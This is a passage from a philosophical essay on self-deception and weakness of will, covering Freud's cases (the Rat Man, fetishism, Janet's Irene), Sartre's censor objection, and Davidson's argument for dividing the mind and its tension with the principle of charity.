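Two other episodes are harder to explain away. The same captain handed him a parcel with new glasses and told him, by mistake, that Lieutenant A had paid the 3.80 crowns due. The Rat Man swore to pay A back and tormented himself for days with plans for doing so, some involving long train journeys. But a few hours before he met the captain, someone else had told him that a woman at the post office had paid. He therefore knew that he owed A nothing while he was making absurd plans to repay him.

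He was also an educated man who laughed at superstition, except when an obsession took hold of him. Then he believed in omens, and remarkable coincidences seemed to confirm them. Freud concluded that he had two separate and contradictory convictions, rather than simply being undecided. Which one he held at a given moment depended on his attitude towards his illness.

Freud traced all this to a conflict of feeling. The Rat Man consciously loved his father and, according to Freud, had unconsciously hated him since childhood. Acts that made no sense together could each express one of these feelings, as when he moved a branch out of the road and then went back to replace it. Davidson later borrowed this episode. Freud thus explained contradictory beliefs by opposed wishes. He also noticed that repression works oddly in such patients. They remember the important events of their lives, but the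 events lose their emotional force and their connection with everything else. Freud remarked that such a patient both knows and does not know these events, because he remembers them without seeing what they mean to him.

### The ego, the id and the superego

Freud had drawn the border between the systems in the wrong place. When he asked his patients to say whatever came into their heads, they often fell silent or changed the subject just as they approached something painful, without knowing that they were avoiding anything. Whatever was doing the repressing was therefore unconscious too, although it had not been repressed. Cavell adds that the older model could not explain how much the unconscious seems to know, since it treated one side as knowing but unwilling to know, and the other as simply ignorant.

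In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Freud divided the mind by function. The id is the source of the drives and wants satisfaction at once. The ego deals with the outside world, tests what is real, and tries to reconcile the person's aims. The superego, which grows out of the child's relation to its parents, holds the ego to a standard and punishes it with guilt. Large parts of the ego and superego are unconscious. Freud compared the ego to a rider who has to control a stronger horse but often has to take it where it wants to go.

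These parts are connected. Freud says that the ego merges into the id lower down, and that only the repressed is sharply cut off from the ego, by the resistance that patients show in treatment. The typical conflict is between a wish and either a belief or a standard. A man may, without contradicting himself, want to hit his employer, know that he would lose his job for it, and feel guilty for wanting to.

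The id, however, raises a difficulty for the view that thinkers must be mostly rational. Freud supposed that a hungry baby at first hallucinates being fed, because the wish directly revives the memory of an earlier feed. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, treats the id as a *module*, meaning a component of the mind that one can isolate by its function, and argues that it would break the rules that Davidson thought any thinker must largely follow. Freud need not have been right about babies for this argument to work, because Gibson holds that if such a module is even scientifically possible, rationality cannot be a condition of having attitudes.

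Davidson could answer that a state that ignores evidence and has no negation is not a belief. The baby's hallucination might be more like an itch or an image. Whether he is right depends on whether the id's states have enough content to count as attitudes, and Freud's view that the unconscious lacks negation and doubt seems to favour Davidson. The argument is stronger against the claim that everything in the mind must be rational, but Davidson did not claim that.

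### Accepting a fact and disavowing it

In *Fetishism* (1927), Freud describes two young men who had each refused to acknowledge the death of a beloved father, one at the age of two and the other at ten. Freud had recently argued that psychosis begins when the ego detaches itself from a piece of reality, so he expected both men to be psychotic, but neither was. He found that only one "current" in their minds had failed to recognize the death, while another had taken full account of it. One of the men alternated throughout his life between assuming that his father was alive and holding him back and assuming that he was entitled to act as his father's successor.

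Freud's main subject in the essay was fetishism, which he thought began in the same way. A small boy discovers that women do not have a penis and takes this as proof that he could lose his own. In Freud's term, he *disavows* the discovery, refusing to accept what he has perceived. A fetish, such as a shoe, later stands in for what is missing. Freud argued that the fetish is evidence for both attitudes, because someone who had simply accepted the fact would not need a substitute, and neither would someone who had never noticed it. Davidson reasons in the same way about D's trouble over the lighting.

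Freud returned to the subject around Christmas 1937 in *Splitting of the Ego in the Process of Defence*, a short, unfinished paper published in 1940, after his death. In it, a nurse threatens a boy with castration. By adopting a fetish, the boy denies the danger and carries on as before, but at the same time he develops a fear of his father, which would be pointless if he felt safe. He does not hallucinate what he wants to see, as a psychotic patient might, and de Mijolla-Mellor notes in *Splitting of the Ego* that for Freud this difference separated perversion from psychosis. The solution works, but Freud says it leaves the boy with "a rift in the ego which never heals".

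Here the two conflicting attitudes to the same fact both belong to the ego, the part of the mind that is supposed to reconcile them. Freud remarks that this seems strange only because we wrongly assume that the ego brings its contents together. Davidson would have found this hard to accept without qualification, because he thought that bringing beliefs together was part of having them.

Freud says little about what keeps the two attitudes apart. He explains why the boy would want to disavow the danger, but a wish to believe something does not by itself explain how a person can go on believing the opposite. The disavowal also may not be a belief. Freud calls it the attitude that fits the wish, and the boy may know about the danger and, out of fear, behave as if he did not. The young man with the dead father is a better example of inconsistent beliefs, since he seems to have used each assumption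 to decide what to do.

### Repression and dissociation

When someone represses a thought, one attitude dominates and the other stays hidden, appearing only in symptoms, dreams and slips. In *dissociation*, a term Freud's generation took from Janet, the person switches between two states, each of which can control speech and action for a time. In the 1915 essay, Freud suggested that the mental activities of patients who seemed to have a double consciousness fall into two groups, and that the same consciousness turns alternately to each.

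Cavell retells Janet's case of Irene, a woman of 23 who had nursed her dying mother while working to support the family, and had hardly slept for sixty nights. She laughed at the funeral and could not remember the death. When Janet pressed her, she said people kept telling her that her mother was dead, and she agreed in order to be rid of them but did not believe it. Yet when she saw an empty bed, she would act out the night of the death. She held a glass of water to the lips of an imaginary person, begged her to drink, climbed onto the bed to arrange the body, and cried out that the corpse had fallen to the floor. This went on for hours and ended in a convulsion and sleep. After several months of treatment, she could tell Janet what had happened.

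Janet thought that Irene had failed to fit the event into the story she could tell about her life. Freud's early collaborator Josef Breuer agreed that hysterical patients' minds split because of the mental state they were in at the time, and that no force pushed the memory out. Freud held this view briefly, then replaced it with his theory of repression.

Cavell argues that we need both ideas, because they divide different things. A repressed thought is complete, and the patient could say it if the repression ended. What Irene acted out may never have become a complete thought. She repeated it in the same form whenever she saw an empty bed, whatever else was going on, and did not treat it as something that had happened to her.

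Irene sincerely denied that her mother was dead, but during the scenes she spoke of a corpse. She drew no conclusions from the scenes, and they did not change with her circumstances. If a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs, as Davidson thought, there is little reason to say that she believed her mother was dead before she could tell the story, and so little reason to say that she had contradictory beliefs. The Rat Man's belief in omens also came and went, but while it lasted he looked for evidence and found it. His case is a much better candidate for two real beliefs, though it is less clear that he held both at once, since each seems to have influenced him only when the other did not.

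### Sartre and the censor

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought that Freud's divisions only moved the problem of self-deception to another part of the mind. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he considers a patient who becomes hostile, or thinks of breaking off treatment, as the analyst gets close to the truth. Sartre asks which part of the patient is resisting. It can't be the conscious self, which doesn't know how close the analyst is and may sincerely want to be cured. Nor can it be the repressed wish, which is pushing toward consciousness. That leaves the censor, which lets harmless wishes through and holds others back. To do this, it must be able to identify each wish and recognize that this one has to stay hidden. Sartre concludes that the censor must be aware of the wish precisely in order not to be aware of it. If so, the censor is deceiving itself, which is the same problem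 the divisions were supposed to solve.

The last step does not follow. According to Bak (1987), in *Philosophical Problems and Paradoxes in the Concept of Self-Deception*, a person who intentionally deceives another believes that something is false, wants the victim to believe that it is true, and brings this about. This is not paradoxical. If Freud's censor is the deceiver and consciousness is the victim, the censor can know what it is hiding and need not deceive itself.

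But this defence puts a second person inside the first, with his own knowledge and plans, and does not explain why he should care what goes on in the drawing room. It also cannot be used for Freud's later model. Cavell thinks Sartre is right about that model, because the ego of 1923 both does the repressing and is the one from whom the truth is hidden. The deceiver and the deceived are again the same agent, though the deception is now unconscious.

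A better reply is to deny that repression requires an agent who knows what is being repressed and intends to repress it. Bak points out that we also say someone has been deceived when nobody planned to deceive him, as when a friend misreads a newspaper aloud or a mirage makes a traveller expect water. If a fear can cause a person to overlook something in a similarly unplanned way, no part of the mind is lying. Sorting things doesn't require understanding them either. A good smoke alarm responds to smoke but not to steam, without believing that there is a fire.

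Sartre could fairly object that a patient's resistance is much more sophisticated than an alarm, since it responds to what the analyst means and appears whichever way he approaches the subject. The reply must therefore explain how avoidance can be sensitive to meaning without being planned. Cavell's explanation relies on a change in Freud's views. Until 1926 Freud held that repression produces anxiety. He then came to see anxiety as a response to danger that sets off repression. Cavell combines this with the idea that perceiving and thinking happen in stages, and that only the last stage is an explicit thought. When a half-noticed situation resembles an earlier frightening one, the resemblance arouses anxiety, which turns the person's attention elsewhere before the thought is complete. No part of the mind therefore has to read a finished thought and decide to suppress it.

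This seems right for many ordinary cases. People can leave a letter from the bank unopened because the envelope makes them uneasy, without knowing what the letter says. The philosopher Mark Johnston made a related suggestion in 1988. He compared how an anxious wish produces a comforting belief to a *tropism*, such as a plant's growth towards light, which serves a purpose although nobody intends it.

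However, Cavell's explanation avoids Sartre's paradox partly by giving up one of the two beliefs. If anxiety stops D from ever quite thinking that he is bald, then he has one false belief and a tendency to feel uneasy under bright lights. That may well be true of many self-deceivers, but it can't be true of the Rat Man, who knew perfectly well that his father was dead and that he didn't owe Lieutenant A any money. Sartre's objection hardly applies to him either, because no censor was hiding these facts. We still need to explain why knowing them made so little difference to what he did.

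### Freud's clinical claims

One can accept that minds divide but reject nearly everything Freud said about why they do. The conceptual claim is that attitudes can influence a person without her knowing it, and that she can hold two attitudes without connecting them. Freud's clinical claims are about causes. He claimed, for example, that the Rat Man's obsessions came from a repressed hatred of his father, and that fetishism comes from a fear of castration.

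Freud's clinical claims are poorly supported. His theory of fetishism was based on a small number of male patients and has never had much independent support, and Cavell notes that few analysts accepted his "death instinct" even when he proposed it. Psychiatrists would now diagnose the Rat Man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They usually treat it with medication, or by having patients face what they fear without performing their rituals, and neither treatment is based on the idea of a repressed wish. Some therapies derived from Freud's do help people with depression, but patients can improve for reasons unrelated to the therapist's theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected more generally that what patients say in analysis is poor evidence of causes, because the analyst may have suggested it to them.

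Janet's ideas have had a mixed reception. Cavell cites research that distinguishes memories people can recount from memories that show only in their behavior, and psychologists still accept a distinction like this. They disagree much more about whether trauma can move an experience from the first kind of memory to the second. The psychologist Richard McNally, among others, has argued that people generally remember horrifying events all too well.

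Davidson took from Freud the ideas that a mind has parts, that each part contains attitudes that make sense together, and that one part can cause changes in another without giving a reason for them. He had to argue for these ideas on other grounds than Freud's clinical claims, since a patient's odd behaviour might be explained without a divided mind. He did not need any of those claims to be true.

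## Davidson's argument for dividing the mind

Davidson's own grounds for dividing the mind come from how we explain people's actions in everyday life. He set them out in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, which grew out of a 1978 lecture to British psychoanalysts, and developed them in later essays. These essays are collected in the posthumous *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

Davidson's main example comes from a footnote about another obsessional patient in Freud's study of the Rat Man. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch in the path. Thinking it could hurt somebody, he throws it into the hedge. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and could still hurt somebody, so he gets off, returns to the park, and puts the branch back where he found it. Freud explained behaviour like this by opposed feelings, one of them unconscious. In Davidson's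 version, the man has an ordinary reason for each thing he does and no hidden feelings.

### Explaining by reasons

Davidson borrows an example from David Hume, who observed that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. This answer explains his exercising only if two conditions hold. First, his wants and beliefs must show that there is something good about exercising, as they do if he wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will help. Second, they must cause him to exercise. A man might want to be healthy and know that running is good for him, but if he is running only because he is late for a train, his concern for his health does not explain why he is running.

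A reason that explains an action is therefore also one of its causes. Davidson uses this point to defend Freud against philosophers such as Antony Flew and Alasdair MacIntyre, who had suggested that psychoanalysis attempts the impossible because it looks for people's hidden reasons and also treats the mind as a system of forces like those in physics. Davidson replies that there is no general conflict between giving someone's reasons and giving causes.

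But explaining an action by the person's reasons also makes it look reasonable, at least from that person's point of view. Once we know the man thought the branch was dangerous in the hedge, it makes sense that he got off the tram. If he had no reason for getting off, we could hardly say he did it intentionally. So it is hard to see how an intentional action could be irrational.

Now suppose the man thinks it over on the tram and decides that, all things considered, going back is not worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, compares the story with a definition from Davidson's earlier essay *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* The man leaves the tram intentionally, believes he could stay on it, and judges that, all things considered, staying would be better. The definition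 does not require him to give in to pleasure or do anything immoral, and this man's weakness is that he goes to too much trouble for other people.

### The Plato Principle and the Medea Principle

According to Plato, Socrates argued that nobody willingly does what he knows to be worse, so people who act badly must be ignorant of something. Davidson uses the name *Plato Principle* for the doctrine that no intentional action can be irrational by the agent's own standards. If this is right, the man must really have thought it best to go back, and there is no irrationality to explain. Davidson rejects the principle because nearly everyone believes that people sometimes act against their better judgement.

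Davidson calls the opposite extreme the *Medea Principle*, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to murder her children. On this view, people can act against their better judgement only when an alien force, such as a passion for revenge, overpowers them. He objects that Medea would then not have killed her children intentionally. It would be as if somebody else had moved her hand, and we could blame her only for not resisting hard enough. Nothing overpowers the man on the tram, who goes back to the park for a reason he could tell us.

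Aristotle suggested that the akratic person temporarily loses touch with something he knows. On this account, the man would have to lose sight of the fact that staying on the tram saves time. Davidson accepts that this sometimes happens, and that people are sometimes overpowered, but he is interested in someone who knows exactly what he is doing and why it is a mistake. Berkich argues that Davidson dismisses Aristotle too quickly, since Davidson's own solution is basically Aristotle's. The two do resemble each other, because Aristotle's akratic man fails to use something he knows, much as Davidson's, as we shall see, fails to apply a principle he has.

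### What the man does wrong

In the earlier essay, Davidson accepted two principles that together seem to make akrasia impossible. As Berkich sets them out, they are roughly these:

- If someone wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes that he is free to do either, then he will do *x* if he intentionally does either of them.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then he wants to do *x* more than *y*.

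So if the man judges that it would be better to stay on the tram than to leave it, he should stay.

Davidson responded by distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgements. The man judges that staying on the tram would be better given all the considerations he knows of. This judgement is conditional, so it does not contradict the unconditional judgement that going back would be better, just as "Given those clouds, it will probably rain" does not contradict "It won't rain". The principles are about unconditional judgements. In Davidson's theory, an intention is itself an unconditional judgement, so when the man forms the intention to go back, he judges that going back is better. He has therefore not contradicted himself so far.

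But the man also believes that people should do whatever they judge to be best, all things considered. Davidson calls this the *principle of continence*, and he thinks the irrationality lies in going against it. The man's desire to move the branch affects his decision in two ways. On the tram, he weighs it against the trouble of going back and decides that the trouble matters more. The desire then causes him to ignore the principle that he should act on that judgment. It gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, but it is not evidence against the principle. Similarly, a referee who wants the home team to win has a motive for ignoring the offside rule, but this is no objection to the rule.

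A simpler example of the same thing involves belief. A young man wishes he had shapely calves, and the wish makes him believe he has them. Davidson points out that the phrase "a reason for believing" is ambiguous. The young man has a good reason to want the belief, because it is pleasant, but this is no evidence that the belief is true. If the wish alone explains his belief, the belief is irrational. He might even know all this and still believe he has shapely calves.

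### From two minds to two parts

In both examples, a desire causes something it gives no reason for. The cause has to be mental for the case to count as irrational. If a blow on the head had made the man on the tram forget his principle, we would feel sorry for him, but we wouldn't call him irrational. Yet we normally explain one mental state by citing another that was a reason for it, and we can't do that in these examples.

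Davidson noticed that this combination is ordinary when two people are involved. Suppose a woman wants her neighbour to come into her garden, so she grows a beautiful flower there. He sees it, wants a closer look, and comes in. Her wish caused his wish and his visit, but it was not his reason for either, and he may know nothing about it. Neither of them has acted irrationally.

This gives Davidson an argument for dividing the mind:

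1. To explain an action or belief by a person's reasons is to show that it was reasonable from her point of view.
2. This kind of explanation cannot tell us why she went against a principle of her own, because she had no good reason to do so.
3. Whatever made her do so must still have been something mental, since otherwise she would be non-rational rather than irrational.
4. So irrationality of this kind needs a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.
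5. There is nothing mysterious about such causes when cause and effect are in different minds.
6. So to explain how they can operate in one person, we must suppose that her mind has parts that affect each other somewhat as different minds do.

For Davidson, a part of the mind is a network of beliefs, desires and other attitudes that support one another, and it must be more consistent than the mind as a whole. One part of the man's mind would contain his judgement that he should stay on the tram and the attitudes that support it. Another would contain his intention to go back, his desire to make the path safe, and his beliefs about where the branch is and how to get there. The boundary between parts falls wherever one attitude affects another without being a reason for it.

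Davidson holds that the man's desire to move the branch must belong both to the part of his mind that judges against moving it and to the part that acts on the desire. To judge that going back was not worthwhile, the man must have weighed the danger of the branch against the trouble of returning. Davidson therefore rejects the old picture in which one part is reason and the other is passion.

### Does the argument need parts?

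Henden (2004), in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, thinks that the flower example does not support the conclusion. The woman's wish causes her neighbour's visit only indirectly, through the flower. The man's desire to move the branch might likewise cause his action indirectly, by first causing him to ignore the principle of continence. According to Henden, this requires only a longer chain of causes, all of which could be in the same part of the mind.

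This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but the longer chain still includes the step that puzzled Davidson, in which a desire makes someone ignore a principle without giving him any reason to reject it. Henden would answer that we can explain this step with familiar psychology, without mentioning parts of the mind. An attractive feature of one option may catch someone's attention, as when a drinker who has decided to stop thinks how calming a glass of wine would be. People also tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A smoker who is trying to quit may accept a cigarette just to end the unpleasant feeling of conflict.

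John Heil had made a similar objection in 1989. He thought that a desire can be stronger than the importance its owner gives it, and that this is enough to explain akrasia. In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen replies that Heil has explained the wrong thing. A strong desire may explain why someone acts against his judgement. But an intention does not contradict a conditional judgement, so Amen thinks we need to explain how someone can act against the principle of continence while he holds it.

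Davidson says that if a person did not have this principle, we could explain his akrasia just by saying that one desire was stronger than another. So the disagreement depends on what having the principle involves. If it is mainly a habit of acting on one's judgement, as Davidson sometimes suggests, it is not very surprising that a strong desire can interrupt it. But if having the principle means that the man is actively opposed to the action even as he gets off the tram, then he holds two attitudes at once that cannot both be right, and it is much more tempting to say that something is keeping them apart.

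Even then, akrasia is not the best case for partition. Davidson says that a typical akratic person understands his own action and his reason for it, and is also aware that another course would be better. But in writing about self-deception, Davidson says that nobody can survey the whole of a divided mind without erasing the boundaries. The man on the tram seems able to survey everything relevant and still go back to the park. If so, it isn't clear what the boundary in his mind prevents him from doing. This problem doesn't arise for a person with contradictory beliefs, because Davidson thinks that at least one of the beliefs would disappear if the person put them together.

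Another complaint is that partition explains nothing. If the boundary is defined as the place where reasons stop working, then citing it only repeats that they have stopped working there. Henden thinks this complaint partly misses the point, because Davidson meant to describe how only part of a person's mind can control what he does. Davidson similarly says that his division leaves unexplained why the parts developed and how one of them produces the action, and that he wanted only to make room for such explanations.

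### What Davidson takes from Freud

Davidson finds three claims in Freud that he thinks any satisfactory account of irrationality must accept:

1. The mind contains a number of semi-independent structures, each with its own thoughts, desires and memories.
2. These structures are like people in some ways, because the attitudes in each of them can combine, as they do in intentional action, to cause further events in the mind or outside it.
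3. When attitudes in one structure affect another, we must sometimes think of them as working like physical forces rather than as reasons.

The comparison with people is open to Sartre's objection that Freud filled the mind with little people who deceive one another. Davidson denies that he needs such people. The man on the tram wants the path to be safe and believes he can make it so, and together these attitudes cause him to ignore his principle. The man himself has these attitudes, and no smaller person inside him has to plan anything.

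Davidson claims much less about the mind's parts than Freud does. He does not say how many there are, what kinds they are, how long they last, or where they come from. A part might exist only while the man is on his way back to the park. Davidson also leaves out the idea most people associate with Freud, that one of the parts is unconscious. He has no objection to unconscious thoughts, and believes they help explain behaviour when a person sincerely denies having the relevant attitude. But someone can be irrational without them, as the man on the tram is.

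Adolf Grünbaum (2001), in *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?*, argues that an account with so much left out is no longer Freud's. Plato divided the soul into three parts, and Aristotle and the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff also proposed divisions that fit Davidson's three claims. Fodor's more recent theory that the brain contains modules for particular tasks, such as recognizing faces, is similar. Davidson had said that the claims were central to Freud's theories. Grünbaum takes this to mean that they distinguish Freud's theories from others, and he thinks Davidson inferred it from the fact that they follow from Freud's more detailed divisions, which are distinctive. That inference would be invalid, because a distinctive theory can have consequences that its rivals share. For example, Euclid's postulate about parallel lines distinguishes his geometry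 from its rivals, but his first four postulates are also true in one of the main non-Euclidean geometries.

Grünbaum is right that the three claims are not distinctively Freudian, although Davidson may have meant only that they appear throughout Freud's mature work. In *Who is Fooled?* (1997), Davidson himself lists Plato, Aristotle, Augustine and Joseph Butler alongside Freud as thinkers who divided the soul. The objection reduces the credit Freud deserves but does not weaken the argument for partition. Grünbaum even grants, for the sake of argument, that we need the three claims to explain some kinds of irrationality, and he advises Davidson to defend his theory independently of Freud.

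Grünbaum also endorses the philosopher Edward Erwin's more troublesome point that if an analysis of self-deception says the mind must have a certain structure, we need evidence that minds really have it. Davidson's answer, as far as he gives one, is that we do not discover the boundaries by introspection, because they are "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities". This makes the boundaries easier to defend, but it means that his argument tells us very little about how the mind works.

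### Carlos and his driving test

In *Deception and Division* (1986), Davidson applies the scheme to belief, using the example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor doesn't sound hopeful. Carlos knows the examiner and thinks that he can be charming, but he realizes that the evidence as a whole suggests that he will fail again. This thought is painful because he hates to fail at anything, so he has a good motive to make himself believe that he will pass. He looks for encouraging signs, or perhaps just dwells on the examiner and thinks about his instructor as little as possible. Eventually he comes to believe that he will probably pass.

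Much of this is sensible. Wanting to feel better isn't irrational, and Davidson doesn't think it is necessarily irrational to arrange to have a certain belief. Someone who dreads a meeting a year from now could write the wrong date in his diary and rely on his bad memory. If the plan worked, he would have the date wrong, but he need not be irrational, because he would have forgotten that the diary entry was false.

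Carlos, however, has not forgotten anything. Davidson thinks Carlos must remain aware that the evidence points to failure, because memory and reality keep threatening his comfortable belief, and he would stop trying to protect it if he did not feel the threat. Some philosophers, such as David Pears, think a successful self-deceiver must hide from himself how he came by his belief. Davidson replies that such a person would end up in a pleasantly consistent state of mind.

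Davidson calls Carlos's condition *weakness of the warrant*. A person has it when he judges that all his available evidence makes something more likely than not, and yet does not believe it. This is akrasia's counterpart in belief. The norm that Carlos violates is the requirement of total evidence, which tells us to believe what all our available evidence best supports. Weakness of the warrant can have any sort of cause, but in self-deception the person brings it on himself. Davidson's full account of what it takes for someone to deceive himself about a proposition *p* is this:

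1. He has evidence on the basis of which he believes that *p* is more likely to be true than false.
2. The thought that *p*, or that he ought rationally to believe it, motivates him to do something that will make him believe not-*p*.
3. He does it with the intention of producing that belief, even if he only turns his attention away from the evidence.
4. The state that motivated him and the belief that he produced exist at the same time.

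Self-deception often involves wishful thinking, but not always. A jealous man may find "evidence" everywhere that his partner is unfaithful, although he badly wants this not to be true.

Davidson locates Carlos's irrationality at the point where the boundary appears, because what creates the boundary is a mental cause but not a reason. The cause is Carlos's desire to avoid the conclusion that he will fail, which cuts off the requirement of total evidence from the rest of his mind. The desire is no reason to ignore the requirement, just as wanting to move the branch was no reason to ignore the principle of continence. In a more extreme case, Carlos would believe outright that he will fail, as D believes that he is bald. That belief would then have to be on the far side of the boundary with the requirement. From there it could go on causing him to believe the opposite, because it would no longer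 work on him as a reason.

It is easier to imagine a wall between two beliefs than a wall around a rule of reasoning. Davidson can't mean that Carlos has stopped weighing evidence altogether, because Davidson holds that nobody could have beliefs without generally following this rule. Carlos even has some evidence that he will pass. But he doesn't put all the evidence about this one question together, which he would do if he were less afraid of the answer. This failure is less dramatic than a wall, but it still distinguishes Carlos's case from the one in Kenya, where Davidson never considered that his guide might be a woman.

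### One mind, not wholly integrated

Davidson warned in a 1982 footnote that he did not want the word "partition" to suggest separate rooms. He explained why in *Who is Fooled?*, where he discusses a newspaper column by William Safire about Ronald Reagan. According to the memoirs of George Shultz, his Secretary of State, Reagan knew that his agents were offering weapons to Iran in exchange for hostages. Safire wrote that Reagan, who denied it, had lied to himself.

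Davidson thinks "lied" is the wrong word. A liar intends to present himself as believing something he does not, and he intends his listener not to notice that intention. Nobody can do that to himself, because he would have to act on an intention while intending not to recognize it. But Reagan could have *deceived* himself in the way Carlos did. He might have both remembered agreeing to the deal and believed that he had not. Most of his other beliefs and desires, about Iran, the hostages and the presidency, would then belong to both parts of his mind. The parts would differ only over the deal and the ideas he needed to support each version of it.

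This overlap is necessary because, given Davidson's holism, Carlos's two beliefs about the test can contradict each other only if both are connected to the same large body of beliefs about tests, cars and examiners. Davidson therefore describes the self-deceiver as having "a single mind not wholly integrated", rather than as two agents who share a body.

Davidson thinks that self-deception ranges from daydreams to psychotic delusions, with no sharp lines between them, and that his scheme fits some cases better than others. Emma Bovary, the heroine of Flaubert's novel, fits it well. After a ball at a marquis's château, she buys a guide to Paris and traces imaginary walks through the city with her fingertip. In Davidson's reading, she longs for the life she thinks other people have, imagines it vividly, acts more and more as if she were living it, and gradually comes to believe in it. Her dull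 marriage stays in her mind throughout, because it is what she is escaping from. Someone could object that for much of the novel Emma is only imagining things. Davidson accepts that self-deception often begins this way, and he gives no test for when imagining has turned into belief.

### Causes that are not reasons but do no harm

Davidson ends *Paradoxes of Irrationality* by pointing out that his scheme also fits people who are not irrational. If he remembers a name by humming a tune, for example, the humming is a mental cause of the memory but not a reason for it. Henden adds that nobody would divide the mind to explain this.

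Self-criticism is a more important example. Suppose a man notices how much he craves praise, decides he would be better off without the craving, and trains himself out of it. His disapproval causes the craving to fade, but the craving itself gives him no reason to lose it, since judged by the craving alone, praise is as desirable as ever. His reason comes from his other values. Davidson observes that we admire this sort of reform, and that some have even thought it the essence of rationality and the source of freedom, yet it has the same structure as the cases he set out to explain. He concludes that a theory that could not explain irrationality could not explain self-improvement either.

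A mental cause that is not a reason is therefore not enough to make someone irrational, even when the cause is in one part of the mind and its effect is in another. The man who craves praise follows his own considered judgement about how to live, while Carlos and the man on the tram go against principles they accept.

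## Whether a divided mind can still be interpreted

Davidson divided Carlos's mind so that Carlos could count as believing both that he will pass his driving test and that he will fail it. But under the principle of charity, an interpreter should look for the reading on which Carlos is most consistent. If we could assign any two inconsistent beliefs to separate parts of a mind, we would never have to ask whether we had misunderstood one of them. This is why Davidson admitted that charity and partition are opposed.

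He described this difficulty as a dilemma. If we explain Carlos's hopeful belief too well, we will find something that makes it reasonable. For example, if we learn that the examiner owes him a favour, then he has good grounds for expecting to pass and isn't irrational. But if we call him incoherent too readily, we lose our grounds for saying what he believes. If he also commiserates with friends who have passed and congratulates those who have failed, we will start to doubt that he means what we do by "pass".

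The danger of explaining irrationality too well may be exaggerated. Gibson points out that someone can hold a belief for a reason and still be irrational, because the reason may be a bad one. A gambler who bets on seven because it hasn't come up all evening has a reason, and we understand him. Henden similarly distinguishes reasons that justify an action from reasons that merely motivate it. This removes part of the dilemma. But Carlos, unlike the gambler, hasn't misjudged what his evidence supports. He knows it suggests that he will fail and believes that he will pass anyway, so we still have to say how much of this kind of irrationality a mind can contain before we can no longer understand it.

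### Small inconsistencies

Davidson says that whether a divided mind can be interpreted is a matter of degree. As with D and his hair, we can tell what Carlos's two beliefs about the test are about because he has many sensible beliefs about cars, roads and examiners.

However, the inconsistency rarely stays small. Davidson says that each of two contradictory beliefs needs others to support it. To go on expecting to pass, Carlos may have to think that his instructor is a pessimist and that the first two examiners were unfair. Each of these thoughts may clash with something else he knows.

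A thought experiment by W. E. Cooper (1980), which Cooper credits to Gilbert Harman, shows how hard it is to say when small errors have become too many. As Gibson retells it, a man called Napoleon starts with true beliefs about cats and dogs. Each day, one of his beliefs about cats becomes a belief about dogs, and one about dogs becomes a belief about cats, until all of them are false. An interpreter who always chose the reading that made the most beliefs true would have to say that Napoleon's word "cat" started to mean dog just after the halfway point. Cooper thinks Napoleon may simply have gone mad. Davidson can agree that nothing special happens at the halfway point, since he holds that the content of a person's beliefs gradually becomes less precise. But he then has no rule for when we should stop attributing beliefs about cats to Napoleon.

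Carlos's sound, consistent beliefs about geography also don't help us decide what he thinks about Friday's test. He tells his friends he will pass, but changes the subject when they mention his instructor. We could say that he believes both that he will pass and that he will fail, but we could also say that he is unsure, or that he is only hoping to pass. Charity favours the last two readings because they don't attribute a contradiction to him. A mind can tolerate a little inconsistency, so Carlos could have both beliefs. But to show that he does, Davidson needs his further claim that Carlos's belief that he will fail keeps him working to believe the opposite.

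### Charity for each part

Another way to reconcile charity with partition is to apply charity to each part of the mind separately. Each part of Carlos's mind would then be a mostly consistent set of attitudes, with the belief that he will pass in one part and the belief that he will fail in another. The interpreter would not have to find Carlos consistent as a whole.

Dividing a mind makes consistency too easy to achieve, because we can sort any collection of beliefs into consistent groups if we use enough groups and no single belief contradicts itself. Even a man who answered every question at random would count as several sensible parts. As Gibson reads him, Davidson avoids this result by still applying charity to the mind as a whole. An interpreter must then find as much consistency as possible in the whole person and divide him only as a last resort. But this leaves charity and partition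 opposed, as Davidson admitted.

If charity did apply to each part, it would also be unclear who has the beliefs. In *Fehler im Haus der Vernunft*, Vogel (2009) argues that an observer who follows Davidson's principles ought to conclude that two people live in Carlos's body. One expects to pass and the other expects to fail, but neither is irrational, any more than two neighbours who disagree about his chances, so the observer would have removed the irrationality she was trying to explain. Vogel also doubts that, if there is only one person, his two sets of attitudes could differ enough to make him irrational.

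Vogel adds that Carlos could never discover his own irrationality. Each part would interpret his behaviour by its own beliefs and find it reasonable. To notice the conflict, he would need a larger set of attitudes that included both parts, and they would then no longer be separate. This objection depends on Vogel's reading of Davidson, on which people are irrational only if they are aware of the inconsistency. But in *Incoherence and Irrationality* Davidson says that the person need not recognize it, and Carlos is assumed not to consider his two beliefs together. The objection is more serious for the man on the tram, who goes back to move the branch even though he knows he has judged against doing so.

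Gibson raises a different problem about evidence. Davidson's interpreter starts from a person's preferences about which sentences are true. If part of Carlos's mind never influenced what he said, the interpreter could not discover what it contained. This would be a serious problem if sentences were the only evidence, but Davidson also says speech gives no more direct access to the mind than other behaviour does. Carlos's belief that he will fail might show in the questions he avoids asking.

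### What the parts share

Davidson can answer that both beliefs belong to one man because the parts of his mind overlap. But having most beliefs in common is not enough to make one person, since Carlos and his instructor also agree about nearly everything to do with cars and examiners. Davidson compares the beliefs that the parts share with the general picture of the world that all rational creatures share. The overlap answers Vogel only if the parts share the very same beliefs, not just similar ones. Carlos has to be told only once that his test has moved to Friday, but somebody has to tell the instructor separately. Carlos is one person partly because whatever he sees, hears or remembers is normally available to all of him.

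But the more the parts share, the harder it is to understand why the contradiction survives. If both parts contain Carlos's memories of failing twice and of his instructor's discouraging remarks, then the hopeful part contains all the evidence against its hope.

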